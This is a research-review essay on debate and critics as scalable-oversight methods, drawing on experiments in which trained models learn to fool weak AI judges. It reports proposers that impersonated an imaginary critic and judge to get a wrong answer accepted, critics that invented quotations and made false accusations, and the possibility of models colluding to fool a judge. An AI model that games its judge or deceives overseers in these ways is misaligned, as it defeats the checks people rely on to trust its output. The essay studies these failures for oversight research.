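When a weak judge can't tell which model won a debate, it may help to have the models resolve the disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each turn, the models look for the specific premise or step on which they differ, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The process ends when they agree or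 after five turns, and a weak judge then reads the transcript and answers the question.

The table averages over two weak judges and three tests.

| Experts | Judge alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Cooperation | Better expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, judges scored 62.1% with cooperation and 49.2% with debate. Exactly one expert was right on every question, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore did not help these judges choose. On the hardest test, Humanity's Last Exam, they scored between 33% and 44% with debate, which is worse than chance. Cooperation did much better, but always trusting the better expert would have scored 64.6%.

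The experts agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. It almost never objected, even when that answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured mainly whether two strong models can settle on the right answer, which is closer to multi-agent debate than to oversight.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. This is because a judge that accepts every consensus scores about the same whatever its ability, while a better judge can make better use of the experts' disagreement in a debate, so debate overtakes cooperation at some level of ability. Cooperation also assumes that both experts are honest, and a weak judge may be unable to tell whether they are.

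### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes with the ability of the overseer and of the model it oversees. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind of rating used in chess, one for each role. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

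p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a general rating based on how often people prefer one model's replies to another's. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, the overseer's role in debate, but more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. They expected the result for debaters, because each debater faces an opponent. The pattern held on two other tests, but on a third, general ability made little difference in either role.

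Another game gave the opposite result. One model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, and as models became more capable, attackers improved much faster than defenders. Debate is more encouraging, since a fixed judge would not do worse as the debaters improve.

They also calculated the success rate of a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain fails if any link fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. With a total gap of 400 general Elo points and the best number of links, debate succeeded 51.7% of the time and the other three games 9% to 14%. Success fell further with larger gaps. The games have different baselines, however. In debate, a judge who picks one of the two debaters at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing.

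This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped a stronger judge less. They measured how much the critic added, whereas Engels and colleagues measured how often the judge was right, and a better judge can be right more often while needing the critic less.

### Why some judges gain and others do not

The size of the gain depends first on what the judge lacks. A judge who can't read the story starts near 50% accuracy, and a quotation from it can supply the missing fact. Most of Carro and colleagues' model judges started above 84%, so they had few errors to correct. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, everyone saw the same problem, but the better critics supplied a check the judge had not made.

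The judge also needs to be able to use what it hears. Kenton and colleagues suspected that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. This suggests that debate helps when the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. Jiang and colleagues' judges may have been too weak for this. Carro and colleagues think the same pattern could explain their results, though they did not directly vary the gap between debaters and judge, and people differ from models in other ways.

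The form of the debate also matters. Kenton and colleagues forced one side to defend a wrong answer, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree. If the critic is free to agree, its choice to agree or object shows the judge its opinion before it makes any argument, which is not the case if it always objects. Some of the difference between the weak results of 2024 and the stronger ones of 2026 could come from this, and some from better models or harder tasks, but these effects are hard to separate.

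An experiment could test this by running both forms on the same problems with the same models, and adding a third condition in which the critic tries to get wrong solutions accepted and right ones rejected. If the judge stayed about as accurate in that condition, it would be checking the critic's claims. A sharp drop in accuracy would mean that the earlier gains came from trusting a critic that happened to be honest.

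## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

A judge that assesses ordinary solutions well may do badly once a model is trained against it. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, but accepts 99% of all solutions that contain a certain confident phrase. If one solution in a thousand contains the phrase, a test on ordinary solutions will hardly ever reveal the weakness. A model that is right 60% of the time averages a reward of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. It averages 0.99 when it uses the phrase, so training makes the phrase more common until the judge accepts almost everything.

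Real models behave much like this when they train against a judge without a critic. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained two small models against several fixed judges, in 12 pairings. In 11, accuracy rose early in training and then fell. Models fooled the better judges less thoroughly, but the results did not show whether fooling them also took longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models that trained against judges that reasoned step by step learned to write answers that exploit a judge. The same tricks raised their scores on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark.

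A critic has a reason to point out such tricks, and a critic that is also being trained can learn to counter new ones. Training also changes what counts as success. Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the critic and any later speeches. The critic can therefore exaggerate or even lie without spoiling the result, as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly.

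### Self-play on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that this kind of training can make a judge more accurate. It used the QuALITY stories again, with the text hidden from the judge. A version of Llama 3 8B argued both sides, and a specially trained GPT-4-Turbo judged. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the software played the debate to its end from each. Training then favoured the speech that had left the judge more confident in the speaker's side, which didn't require knowing the right answer.

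The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain. The debater learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant tended to quote less and repeat itself. Debaters that did well with this judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no special training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge they were trained with.

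Rebuttals seem to have helped the judge little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The gain may again have come mostly from quotations that showed the judge what was in the story. The experimenters assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment could not show whether training improves the answers a model gives on its own.

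### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues, whose 2024 debates involved no training, tested this in August 2026 on competition-style mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train, as the judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

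One model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. It could reason privately before each speech, but the judge and the other player saw only the finished text. The judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, regardless of any errors in the working. Each player's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes.

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the first, the judge read only the solution, with no critic. In the second, a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. The second method gives a rough upper limit on what the model could have learned from a perfect judge.

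| Training | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. The 45% also depends on a single run with the answer key, so repeating the experiment could easily change it.

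### After the peak

Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened later in training. Accuracy peaked and then declined without a critic, but with one it levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed there. This matters because a developer with no answer key can't see the peak, so doesn't know when to stop training.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

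MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right solutions and 6 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.69. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, which then accepts 69 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.33. But the share of solutions accepted rises from 69% to 93%, so anyone who sees only the reward would think the proposer had improved. In the actual experiment, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one.

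### What the models learned to do

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write fake reviews of its own work. In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task was to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type it at any point in the afternoon. For each set of k letters remaining from the first seven, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all such sets gives 704.

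The proposer had added comments below its solution from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic. The real judge accepted 128. This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The real judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The proposer did not develop these habits in debate, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. In one debate, the proposer found a lower bound for a quantity and treated the bound as attainable. The critic replied that no positive numbers satisfying the problem's conditions reach that bound, and the judge rejected the answer.

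The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems and stopped conceding that solutions were right. It was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for confirming them. Critics prompted to attack ended up behaving the same way.

Reward also overrode instructions in a more useful case, when Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Early in training, one of them wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The proposers later stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This is a mild test, since a prompt is easier to overcome than an aim learned in training. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win, and that models with hidden aims could collude to fool the judge.

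Two simpler defences failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the model learn to fool the judge sooner. Asking the proposer for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### A weaker judge and a reply to the critic

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself and more reliant on the debaters. They compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer. Each added speech made the judge more reliable and the proposer more accurate. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge, but training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

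Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals barely helped in debates between untrained models. The critics' behaviour may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. Elasky's critics could agree with a correct solution, leaving little to rebut. Against the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues' trained critics routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose these false claims. The rebuttals were not good examples of honest argument either, as they used capital letters and made accusations against the critic, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after reading a rebuttal.

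### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong ones earn about the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for going over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, although critics with 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think that debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

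The critic's advantage comes partly from speaking second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. A word limit on the critic offsets this but also makes subtle mistakes harder to explain. For a long proof or a large program, 150 words may be too few even for an honest critic.

Debate training is also slower. Kenton and colleagues made each update to the model a quarter of the usual size to keep training stable, and only half the training examples taught it to solve problems. Accuracy rose by about two points at its peak, on one kind of task where every problem has a definite answer. A judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when the debate is about a question of taste or a research plan.

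### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less reassuring results. They trained Qwen3-30B on problems from MATH, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. In debates where it spoke twice, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

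The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because right answers only had to receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's verdicts are correct only 28% of the time, yet a right answer still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. This difference may disappear as the critic improves, as seems to have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

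Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions well. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Kenton team's own experiment, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. The team also used more capable models and adjusted all the models' parameters.

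The word limit seems to me at least as likely an explanation. Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic take over when there was no limit. The critic spoke last in their main experiment too, so having the last word can't be the whole cause. Repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with critiques of at most 100 words would be a fairly easy way to test this. Wells and colleagues also ran each method only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

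### Picking the best of many critiques

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated their effect by selection. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the judge rates highest. A larger n puts more pressure on the judge, somewhat as longer training does. With a critic, the ideal choice is the answer a that survives the harshest critique c:

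choose a to maximise min over c of J(a, c),

where J is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs for the Lean proof checker). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A small Qwen model was the main judge.

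On the programming questions, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect and also helped on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on Lean. Letting the proposer think for as many extra tokens as the debate used worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles, but better on Lean.

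Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. To see how that can happen, suppose the judge alone rates a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so the wrong one ranks higher. An ordinary critique lowers the ratings to 0.3 and 0.6, which puts the right one first. A harsher critique might lower them to 0.1 and 0.4, but the order stays the same. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's ratings over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest made little difference except on programming questions with rebuttals.

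A harsher critique may also win for a faulty reason. One program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, it gave 6. The winning critique gave 4 as the correct answer and convinced the judge. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

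The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether the critic also has to improve. In Arcadia Alignment's study, an ordinary prompted critic was enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

Best-of-n selection can choose only among answers that the model already writes, whereas training can make a very rare habit, such as impersonating the judge, more frequent. Such habits also carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge generalized to new problems better than skill at mathematics did, perhaps because one trick can work on any problem. A frozen critic cannot adapt to a trick that appears halfway through training. However, the evidence against frozen critics comes from preliminary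 runs that the researchers describe only briefly. With 28 questions, the Arcadia study may also have been too small to detect a small benefit from stronger critics.

Even a critic that learns may be limited by its judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic separately, using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.
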